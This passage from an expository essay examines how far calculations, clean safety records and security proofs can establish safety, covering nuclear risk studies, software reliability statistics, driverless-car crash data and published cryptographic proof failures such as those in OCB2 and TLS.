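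After heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but not of the way Rasmussen's team had used it. They found that the study had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which made reactors look too safe, but had also left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which made reactors look too dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether the overall probability of a melted core was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty stated in the study was much too small.

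One of their objections, which applies to any study of this type, was that it is "conceptually impossible" to make an event tree or fault tree complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can only give reasonable assurance that whatever they left out contributes little. Frank von Hippel, a reviewer, went further in a footnote, doubting that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience alone could show. How far experience can bound the probability of a rare failure is a separate statistical problem.

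The reviewers still recommended that the NRC use the method more. The method had shown that small leaks, human errors and *transients* (disturbances in a reactor's normal operation) contributed heavily to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. They advised analysts with poor data to map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge, without pressure to put numbers on everything.

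In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as saying that it did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Supporters of the study disputed parts of the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. But it also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint.

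In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Wellock writes that the accident restored the study's credibility, because the study had identified the main weaknesses behind it. This fits the first two steps of Doorn and Hansson's argument. The study had been useful for showing where the dangers lay, but its total probability was in serious doubt, and one accident could not show whether that total was right.

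### Layers as a principle or as a result

The hardest question was whether a good enough calculation could justify removing a layer of defence. It came up in 1966, when experts realised that the melted core of a large reactor might burn through its vessel and breach the containment building. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so redundant that the containment would not have to be designed to withstand a meltdown. One of its executives mocked the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Clifford Beck, an adviser to the regulators, replied that the company had missed the value of independent defences that "differ in nature and in objective".

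The AEC still required containment but softened the rules for it. A 1965 draft required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". An industry association argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". A meltdown did occur at Three Mile Island, and the containment kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. General Electric had correctly warned that regulators were concentrating on a few large accidents and overlooking the small mishaps that could lead to one.

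The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards later named the two positions in a 1999 letter, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*. In the "structuralist" view, designers apply multiple and redundant measures until the design meets its safety objectives. In the "rationalist" view, layers of defense compensate for what the risk analysis can't establish.

A simple calculation shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose analysts calculate that a core will melt once in a million years, and that the containment would fail in one meltdown out of ten. A large release of radioactive material would then happen once in ten million years with the containment and once in a million years without it. Even the higher rate would meet the informal goal that AEC staff had adopted for major accidents, so on these figures the containment looks like an unnecessary expense.

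Now suppose the analysts have overlooked a cause that makes meltdowns happen once in 10,000 years. If that cause doesn't also damage the containment, the containment reduces large releases from one in 10,000 years to one in 100,000, and so prevents a hundred times as many as the analysts thought. The more they have underestimated the chance of a meltdown, the more releases the containment prevents. A structuralist can therefore argue that a risk calculation is poor evidence for removing a protection against errors in risk calculations.

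Rationalists reply that the same argument would justify a second containment, and a third. Layers cost money and make a plant more complicated, so there has to be a reason to stop adding them. The committee proposed limiting the use of layers according to how uncertain the risk assessment was. Under this approach, a well-understood pump might need one backup, while a danger that analysts can hardly model would need several different defences.

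Counting layers is not enough in either case. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan flooded backup generators and electrical equipment, which disabled several safety systems at once because layers that had looked separate were all vulnerable to water. OECD NEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* reports that the accident raised questions about how effective defence in depth was.

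The latest American reactor rules still require both approaches. A new licensing route took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that applicants who choose it must provide defence in depth and carry out a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic evaluation. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a broader overhaul that would also cover existing plants. Its aims include removing outdated requirements and relying more on risk assessment, gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*.

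Some critics consider the April rule too cautious. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute objects that the rule limits how far a design may rely on any single feature. It argues that for reactors with strong inherent safety, this can force designers to add layers that make the plant more complex without materially changing the risk. That may be true of the calculated risk, but new types of reactor have the shortest operating records, so engineers have had the fewest chances to find out what the calculation leaves out.

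## How much a clean safety record can prove

New types of reactor have short operating records, and even a long record without accidents proves less than it seems to. A short calculation shows the most that such a record can prove.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. A trial could be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or one demand on a reactor's shutdown system. The chance of getting through all n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean record would be a great stroke of luck, so a clean record counts against high values of p. Statisticians usually rule out any value that would make the record less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value satisfies

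(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1 in 100 after 300 trials and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and three failures raise it to about 7.8/n.

If each year of the Silver Bridge's life had been an independent trial, its 39 years without a collapse would have ruled out only an annual chance of collapse above about 1 in 13. A risk just below that limit would still be far too high for a bridge that people drive over to get to work.

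### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, a common target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this target isn't excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

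By the 3/n bound, a clean record must cover 3 billion hours to support that target. One unit running day and night would take about 340,000 years to log that many hours, and 1,000 units would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. They also asked whether engineers could demonstrate high reliability faster by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as testers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

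Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Trial and error therefore removes common failures well but rare ones very slowly, even when every repair works.

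Testing can go faster than normal use if the system rarely receives inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and testers can try ten inputs a second, the test takes about 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second in use, so testing it at that rate would save no time.

The aviation target excluded software faults. Regulators knew that nobody could measure these faults with enough confidence, so the certification guidance set no numerical limit for them. Developers instead had to follow good practice and document it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice provides far less assurance than the target requires.

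They preferred to design the surroundings so that less depends on the software. British nuclear guidance at the time assumed that safety-critical software could never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of that rate. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that a proposed British reactor required a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

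### From a clean record to a prediction

The 3/n bound shows which failure rates would make a clean record unlikely. It doesn't give the probability that the system will fail tomorrow. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the observer's probability that it will survive another t hours is

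t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the observer should expect only even odds of another 1,000, a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that engineers usually know more than this observer, so they also calculated how confident an observer must have been before testing to be satisfied afterwards. They supposed that a system needed even odds of surviving a million hours and had run for 1,000 hours in testing without a failure. In one of their examples, an observer who thinks after the test that the system meets this requirement must already have given it a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours. The test raised that to 50 percent, so nearly all the observer's confidence came from what they believed before the test.

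A similar formula applies to best practices. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its uses, an observer who started from ignorance should put the probability that the next use will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent, which is respectable for a method but far short of one failure in a billion hours. The formula also assumes that the next project is like the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

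### The record of driverless cars

American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. The distance is 3 divided by the human death rate, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

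This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If driverless cars had a death rate similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If they were 20 percent safer, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

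Google's project became the company Waymo, which carries paying passengers without a driver. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case. But that distance is enough only if there were no deaths, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. It has much better evidence about less severe crashes, which happen more often. The table gives approximate counts calculated from Waymo's percentages.

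| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |

On these figures, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Three serious crashes is a small number, and Waymo may have been lucky, but the 95 percent upper bound for a count of three is about eight, far below 58.

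The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked an earlier part of the record, covering 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

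Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars cause less harm in ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence about dangers that ordinary traffic doesn't reveal. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as one new risk. An attack through shared software could affect many cars on the same day, so the cars' miles are not independent trials of that danger.

### When a record stops applying

The statistician's bound holds only if the system stays the same, its use resembles the test, and people notice its failures. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes an online discussion in which Strigini agreed with the RAND study's conclusion and noted that the calculation assumes no change in the car or in how people use it.

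Driverless cars change because developers keep updating their software. Suppose a company drives 300 million miles without a death, using ten software releases for 30 million miles each. If the company treats them as one system, the upper bound on the death rate is one per 100 million miles. For the newest release alone, the bound is ten per 100 million miles. Pooling the miles makes sense if updates rarely make the car more dangerous, but that is an engineering claim that the pooled record can't prove. Waymo pools its releases because smaller groups of miles would give weaker statistics, and it evaluates each new release separately before using it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that trying to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one might be. A physical system can change without anyone updating it, as the Silver Bridge did while its crack grew.

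A safety record may also come from conditions that differ from those of a new use. The cities where Waymo operates have no appreciable snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways, so its 271 million miles are poor evidence of how safely its cars would drive on a freeway in a snowstorm. Developers can simulate snow, but He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that simulations can underestimate risk when the simulated car or its surroundings differ from the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. But the tester then has to trust both the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer was right.

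If testers notice only a fraction q of the failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(qn), so it doubles when half the failures go unnoticed. Comparing two records is harder because failures may be reported differently in each. About half of all crashes with human drivers go unreported, while companies with driverless cars have had to report even minor scrapes. To correct for this, IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads in which a car's automation was engaged, sometimes with a person supervising it. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22 percent of these crashes to the police.

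Other differences may make Waymo look safer than it is. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California carried no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not its cars are occupied, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply, because if empty cars explained most of the drop in injuries, injuries should have fallen much further than airbag deployments.

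A test that tries each task only once can also hide failures. Suppose testers ask an AI model 1,000 questions once each, and it answers 970 correctly. It may be unable to answer the other 30, in which case its score would stay the same if the testers repeated the exam and counted only questions it got right every time.

Suppose instead that the model always gets 900 of the questions right and has a 70 percent chance on each of the other 100. It would still average 970 on one try. If the testers asked every question five times, it would get only about 17 of those 100 right all five times, because 0.7⁵ is about 0.17, and its score for consistent answers would be about 917. Somebody who plans to give the model the same tasks every day needs the second score, which a single run can't measure.

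### Large claims from small tests

Theory can reduce the testing needed by splitting a system into parts. Engineers who calculate the reliability index similarly measure loads and strengths separately, so they don't have to wait for buildings to collapse.

In software, the best-known attempt is *N-version programming*. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their answers. With three programs, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two of them fail on the same input. Suppose each fails once in a million inputs. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails together once in a million million inputs. There are three pairs, so the probability that the system fails is about

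3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one input a second, testers need about five weeks of running without a failure to support the claim about each program. Testing the whole system to the same standard would take about 32,000 years. The five-week tests can replace that longer test only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that without this assumption, the chance that such a system fails in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

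Testers can't easily check whether programs fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure, even though joint failures would be about 1,000 times as frequent as they thought.

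### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programs written separately from the same specification, ran each one on a million inputs, and counted how often several failed on the same input.

The programs were individually good, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. The 27 programs form 351 pairs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs (351 × 0.0007² × 1,000,000). The actual number was much higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

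One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, every program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence predicts that two programs will fail together once in a million inputs. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall. The joint failure rate is a hundred times the prediction, even though neither team copied the other. In general,

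P(both fail) = m² + v

where m is the average chance of failure and v is the variance in that chance from one input to another. Independence gives the right answer only if v is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes a passage in which Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem their programmers solved, but Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

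Extra versions can still improve reliability. In the example above, two programs fail together only a tenth as often as one fails alone. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that diverse versions help, but much less than they would if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. Versions written by one model may share even more mistakes than programs written by different people, so their failures still need to be checked for overlap.

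### Starting from engineering evidence

The observer who knew almost nothing had good reason to expect only even odds. Bayesian statisticians answer these pessimistic results by pointing out that an engineer who has inspected a simple, carefully built program knows more. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software contains no relevant fault and so will never fail.

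Conservative Bayesian methods build on this idea. The assessor states the probability θ that the system has no relevant fault, and doesn't have to describe any other beliefs in detail. If the system does have a fault, let its failure rate be λ. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t₀ + t))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt₀)]

The assessor then uses the value of λ that minimizes this chance. The table compares the results with the prediction from near-ignorance.

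| Belief before the test | Chance of another clean period as long | Chance of one ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally plausible | 50% | 9% |
| 50% chance of no fault | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% chance of no fault | at least 97% | at least 93% |

Prior evidence therefore helps a lot, even with a deliberately pessimistic assumption about everything else. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the system has no fault needs about 40 million failure-free hours before the chance of failure in the next hour falls below one in a billion, while the near-ignorant observer needs a billion hours. One unit would take about 4,500 years to run for 40 million hours, but 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each could do it in 13 years. So the method can strengthen confidence while a system is in service, but it can't supply that much confidence before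 the first flight.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a related method that avoids the trouble Knight and Leveson found. It uses a complicated main program and a backup simple enough that it may have no faults. The system fails only if both programs fail on the same input, and the backup can fail only if it has a fault. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on the input, so an input that is hard for the main program doesn't make a fault in the backup more likely. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that the main program fails multiplied by the chance that the backup is faulty. If those are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 100,000. But the assessor can still be wrong about both numbers for the same reason, for example because both programs follow a mistaken specification.

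Both methods depend on a starting probability that is hard to justify. A company might claim a 90 percent chance of no fault because its last eight products had none. But to rule out faults in those products that hadn't shown up yet, it would need the long records that the method was supposed to replace. Engineers could get better evidence by counting how often their methods fail. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting this evidence even for mathematical proofs about software, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

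## What a proof of safety rests on: cryptography and verified software

No one has yet fully counted the "proved" properties that turned out to be false, but cryptographers and software researchers have published many cases. Unlike builders of boilers and bridges, cryptographers also have to deal with people who are trying to make their systems fail.

### Attackers look for the untested case

An attacker can search for the input that makes a system fail, whereas the wind at Tacoma Narrows reached the speed that twisted the deck by chance. Suppose a program mishandles one input in 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. If users send it a billion random inputs a second, they will take nearly 600 years, on average, to trigger the fault. After a year without a failure, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below about one in 10¹⁶, which is correct for those users. But somebody who reads the code and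 spots the fault can send the bad input on the first try. The bound holds only if future inputs resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover an input chosen to trigger the fault.

Bluetooth had a flaw of this kind. When two devices pair, each sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a curve, and both calculate a shared secret key from these points. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes an attack that Biham and Neumann found about 20 years after Bluetooth's release. The six digits depended only on the first coordinates, so an attacker sitting between the devices could change the second coordinates to zero and the numbers would still match. A quarter of the time, both devices then calculated a key of zero, which the attacker also knew.

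The attack worked on every implementation of Bluetooth. Honest devices always send valid points on the curve, so even billions of ordinary pairings would not have revealed the flaw.

### From unbroken ciphers to reductions

For most of history, people trusted a cipher because they knew of nobody who had broken it. The Vigenère cipher dates from 1553, and its users called it indecipherable until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way to break it in 1863. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a cipher than for a boiler, because a boiler explosion is hard to hide, while people who break a cipher have good reason to keep quiet.

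Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a reply to Rahimi's speech about alchemy, also compares this early period of cryptography to alchemy. That period ended with Claude Shannon, who defined secrecy mathematically in the 1940s, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who proposed in 1976 to base secrecy on problems that are hard to compute.

According to Koblitz and Menezes, a modern security proof has four parts: an exact description of the scheme, a definition of what the attacker wants and can do, a list of assumptions, and the proof itself. For encryption, the definition might let the attacker choose two messages, receive one of them encrypted, and try to identify which one it was. Guessing succeeds half the time, so the scheme is secure if no attacker with a stated amount of time can succeed with probability above ½ + ε, for some tiny ε.

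The proof is usually a *reduction*, which shows how to turn any method of breaking the scheme into a method of solving a problem that researchers believe is hard. Digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a secret key, are a simple example. The signer publishes a function f that is easy to compute but only the signer can undo. A *hash function* h turns any message m into a random-looking number. The signature on m is the number s for which f(s) = h(m), and anyone can check it.

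Suppose a forger can produce a false signature with probability ε after looking up the hash values of up to q messages. A researcher who has a number y, and wants to find x such that f(x) = y, can use the forger as follows:

1. The researcher supplies the hash values. For all but one message, the researcher picks a random number r and gives f(r) as the hash value. If the forger asks for a signature on that message, the researcher can answer with r.
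2. For one message chosen at random, the researcher gives y as the hash value.
3. If the forger then forges a signature on that message, the signature is a number x for which f(x) = y, and the researcher has undone f.

The researcher picks the right message about once in q attempts, so this method undoes f with probability about ε/q. If nobody can undo f with probability above δ, then ε is at most about qδ.

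Take δ = 2⁻⁸⁰, which is less than one in a million billion billion, and let the forger look up 2³⁰ hash values, about a billion. Then

ε ≤ 2³⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰

The scheme's guarantee is therefore a billion times weaker than the assumption behind it. Cryptographers call this factor a *tightness gap*. The loss may come from the proof alone, in which case a better proof can shrink it. For signatures based on the RSA function, Coron replaced the number of hash values in the formula with the number of signatures the forger sees. If the forger sees 2²⁰ signatures (about a million), the bound improves to about 2⁻⁶⁰.

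The proof also assumes that the hash function behaves like a truly random one, which no real hash function does. Koblitz and Menezes consider this assumption fairly harmless, because in more than 20 years it has failed only for schemes that researchers designed to make it fail.

A scheme with a security reduction still needs a track record, but it can rely on that of an older problem. Mathematicians have been trying to factor large numbers for centuries, and their failures are evidence that a signature scheme with a tight reduction from factoring is secure, even if it was published last month and nobody has had time to attack it.

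### The case against "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, a mathematician who helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography, and the cryptographer Alfred Menezes have criticised such proofs since 2004. They object to the term "proof of security", which suggests certainty and discourages outsiders from asking questions. They would prefer "argument", but they don't want researchers to stop writing the proofs.

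Lack of tightness is one of their main complaints, because designers often choose key sizes as if the gap didn't exist. A well-known theorem supports encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For one reasonable choice of key size, Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴. If somebody broke the average case in one second, the theorem would imply only that the supposedly hard problem could be solved in 2⁵⁰⁴ seconds, and a problem that takes that long is still hard. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think lattice encryption is strong at that key size, though it may be.

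Gaps also grow with the number of users. An attacker who will accept any one of 2³⁰ accounts may be up to 2³⁰ times as likely to succeed as one who targets a particular account. If the chance of breaking into each account is at most 2⁻⁵⁰, the bound on the chance of breaking into at least one is only 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Ignoring a gap can be dangerous. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS proved that it was secure for large enough keys, then chose the actual key size based on the best attacks known at the time. They intended a forgery to take 2¹²⁸ operations. In 2019, Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations, about eight billion times fewer, without contradicting the proof.

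A second complaint is that the definitions leave out things attackers use. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, combined encryption and authentication safely. His proof omitted the padding, the extra bytes that fill the last block of a message. Two years later, other researchers showed that an attacker could recover some of the text by sending altered messages and timing how quickly the receiver rejected them, which revealed whether the padding was correct.

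The next version of TLS reduced the timing difference, and its designers thought nobody could exploit what was left. A proof published in 2011 assumed that the receiver revealed nothing about why it rejected a message. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining difference.

Both proofs were correct for the systems they described. But cryptographers learned what to include in those descriptions by studying failures, much as engineers learned about boilers. Bluetooth is a similar case. Lindell had published a "rigorous proof of security" for its pairing method nine years before the attack. His version computed the six digits from the whole of each point, so the owner would have noticed the change.

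A proof can also encourage a designer to remove a protection. An older method for agreeing on a key required each user to check that the other's public key was valid, to stop a known attack. When Krawczyk designed a faster variant, he left out the check because his proof did not seem to need it. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the new method were open to the same attack. The engineers who dropped the stiffening truss from suspension bridges had reasoned much as Krawczyk did.

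Defenders of security proofs reply that working without them is worse. Katz, Lindell and Goldreich credit rigorous proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science, and regard anything less as merely heuristic. Lindell justified his work on Bluetooth by pointing out that people had often found flaws in unproven key-exchange methods, sometimes years after release. Victor Shoup once made a much stronger claim, that a proof rules out "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined".

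Shoup's claim holds only for attacks that the definition covers, and the TLS and Bluetooth attacks were outside it. The weaker defence is convincing, and Koblitz and Menezes accept much of it. They agree that a proof forces designers to be precise and rules out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. Their long list of failures has the same weakness as Sibly and Walker's list of bridges. It shows that proofs can fail in many ways, but not how often they fail or whether schemes without proofs do better.

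### OCB2: an error in the proof itself

The TLS proofs were valid but described the wrong system, whereas the proof for OCB2 was itself wrong. OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages and attaching a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of security, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. In 2018, Inoue and Minematsu's *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* showed how to forge a message after seeing a single encrypted one.

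OCB2 uses a *block cipher* E, which scrambles one block of bits with a secret key. OCB2 hides each block further by combining it with a secret mask based on L, a number that changes with every message. The symbol ⊕ means adding two blocks bit by bit without carrying, so x ⊕ x = 0. Multiples such as 2L and 4L follow special rules, under which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L.

Let λ be a fixed, public block that stands for the length of a full block. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message of two blocks, λ and M. The result is

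C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ λ)

C₂ = M ⊕ E(4L ⊕ λ)

The attacker then sends the receiver a message of only one encrypted block, C₁ ⊕ λ, with the tag M ⊕ C₂. The receiver treats this block as the last one, and decrypts it by adding E(2L ⊕ λ), which gives 2L ⊕ λ. To check the tag, the receiver computes

E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ λ) = E(4L ⊕ λ) = M ⊕ C₂

The tag matches, so the receiver accepts a message that the sender never wrote. The forgery works every time, takes almost no computation, and doesn't depend on which block cipher OCB2 uses.

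Rogaway's proof had two stages. He showed that the masked cipher was secure as long as its users followed certain rules about the masks, and that OCB2 was secure if the masked cipher behaved ideally. But OCB2 breaks those rules by masking both sides of the cipher for every block except the last, where it masks only one side. By shortening the message, the attacker made the receiver use the mask 2L in one way after the sender had used it in the other. The error was in the step that joined the two stages, and experts overlooked it for 14 years.

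The researchers who found the attack had been rereading the proof for educational purposes when they noticed what looked like a tiny gap. They first tried to repair it, because they believed the design was secure. Within weeks, other researchers had extended the attack to recover entire messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined these results and reported that ISO was removing OCB2 from its standards. The attack does not work on OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2, and a small change to the last block repairs OCB2.

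An error in a proof doesn't always mean that the scheme is insecure. Koblitz and Menezes list dozens of flawed proofs, including one for a widely used padding method that had a gap nobody noticed for seven years. Researchers later repaired some of these proofs or proved slightly weaker results, but other schemes turned out to be completely insecure. Until someone finds out whether a scheme with a flawed proof is secure, its users can rely only on its track record.

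A computer that checks every step of a proof should catch a mistake like the one in OCB2, provided the proof includes the rules about masks, but it can't check whether the theorem describes the real system. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) warns that computer-checked proofs in cryptography remain highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking this wording often takes human experts. For example, in 2019 Drucker and Gueron discovered an attack on the latest version of TLS that misled one party about whom it was talking to. An automated analysis of the protocol and several handwritten proofs had all missed it.

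### Hard problems and failed attempts

Even a correct and tight reduction depends on the underlying problem being hard, which nobody can prove for most such problems. Financial Cryptography (2004) quotes a textbook's "Fundamental Tenet of Cryptography", which is that if many smart people have failed to solve a problem, it probably won't be solved soon. Proofs of security therefore rest on what this report calls a heuristic safety practice.

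Some of these records are much better than others. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though a solution is easy to check. The first is that many people have tried and failed to find fast methods, which the post calls worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The second, which it presents as more compelling, is that a fast method for one central problem in the class would give fast methods for all of them. Because of this link, failure to find a fast method for any of these problems is also evidence that the others are hard.

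Newer assumptions often have no such support. In 2013 Garg, Gentry and Halevi introduced a tool called a multilinear map, and cryptographers used it to design many new schemes. Researchers soon disproved four versions of the assumption behind it. Attackers recovered the key of another encryption scheme in a few seconds, though breaking it was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ operations.

Koblitz and Menezes add that researchers have little incentive to test obscure assumptions. Disproving one may not break the scheme, and the designers can publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption. An obscure problem may therefore look hard mainly because few people have tried to solve it.

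We can't use the 3/n bound to turn such a record into a probability, because nobody counts the attempts and they are not independent. Researchers go to the same lectures and try the same techniques. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, and their programs still failed on the same inputs. A long record of failed human attempts is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who has different ideas.

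### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 that problem arose in practice for the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a well-known assumption in computer science that Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Under ETH, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Under a stronger version, SETH, roughly no method does much better than trying all the settings for formulas with longer clauses.

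Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, OpenAI published an AI's proof that ETH is false, with a version for the proof checker Lean, and Anthropic followed with its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new method's running time. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

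2^O(n log log n / √log n)

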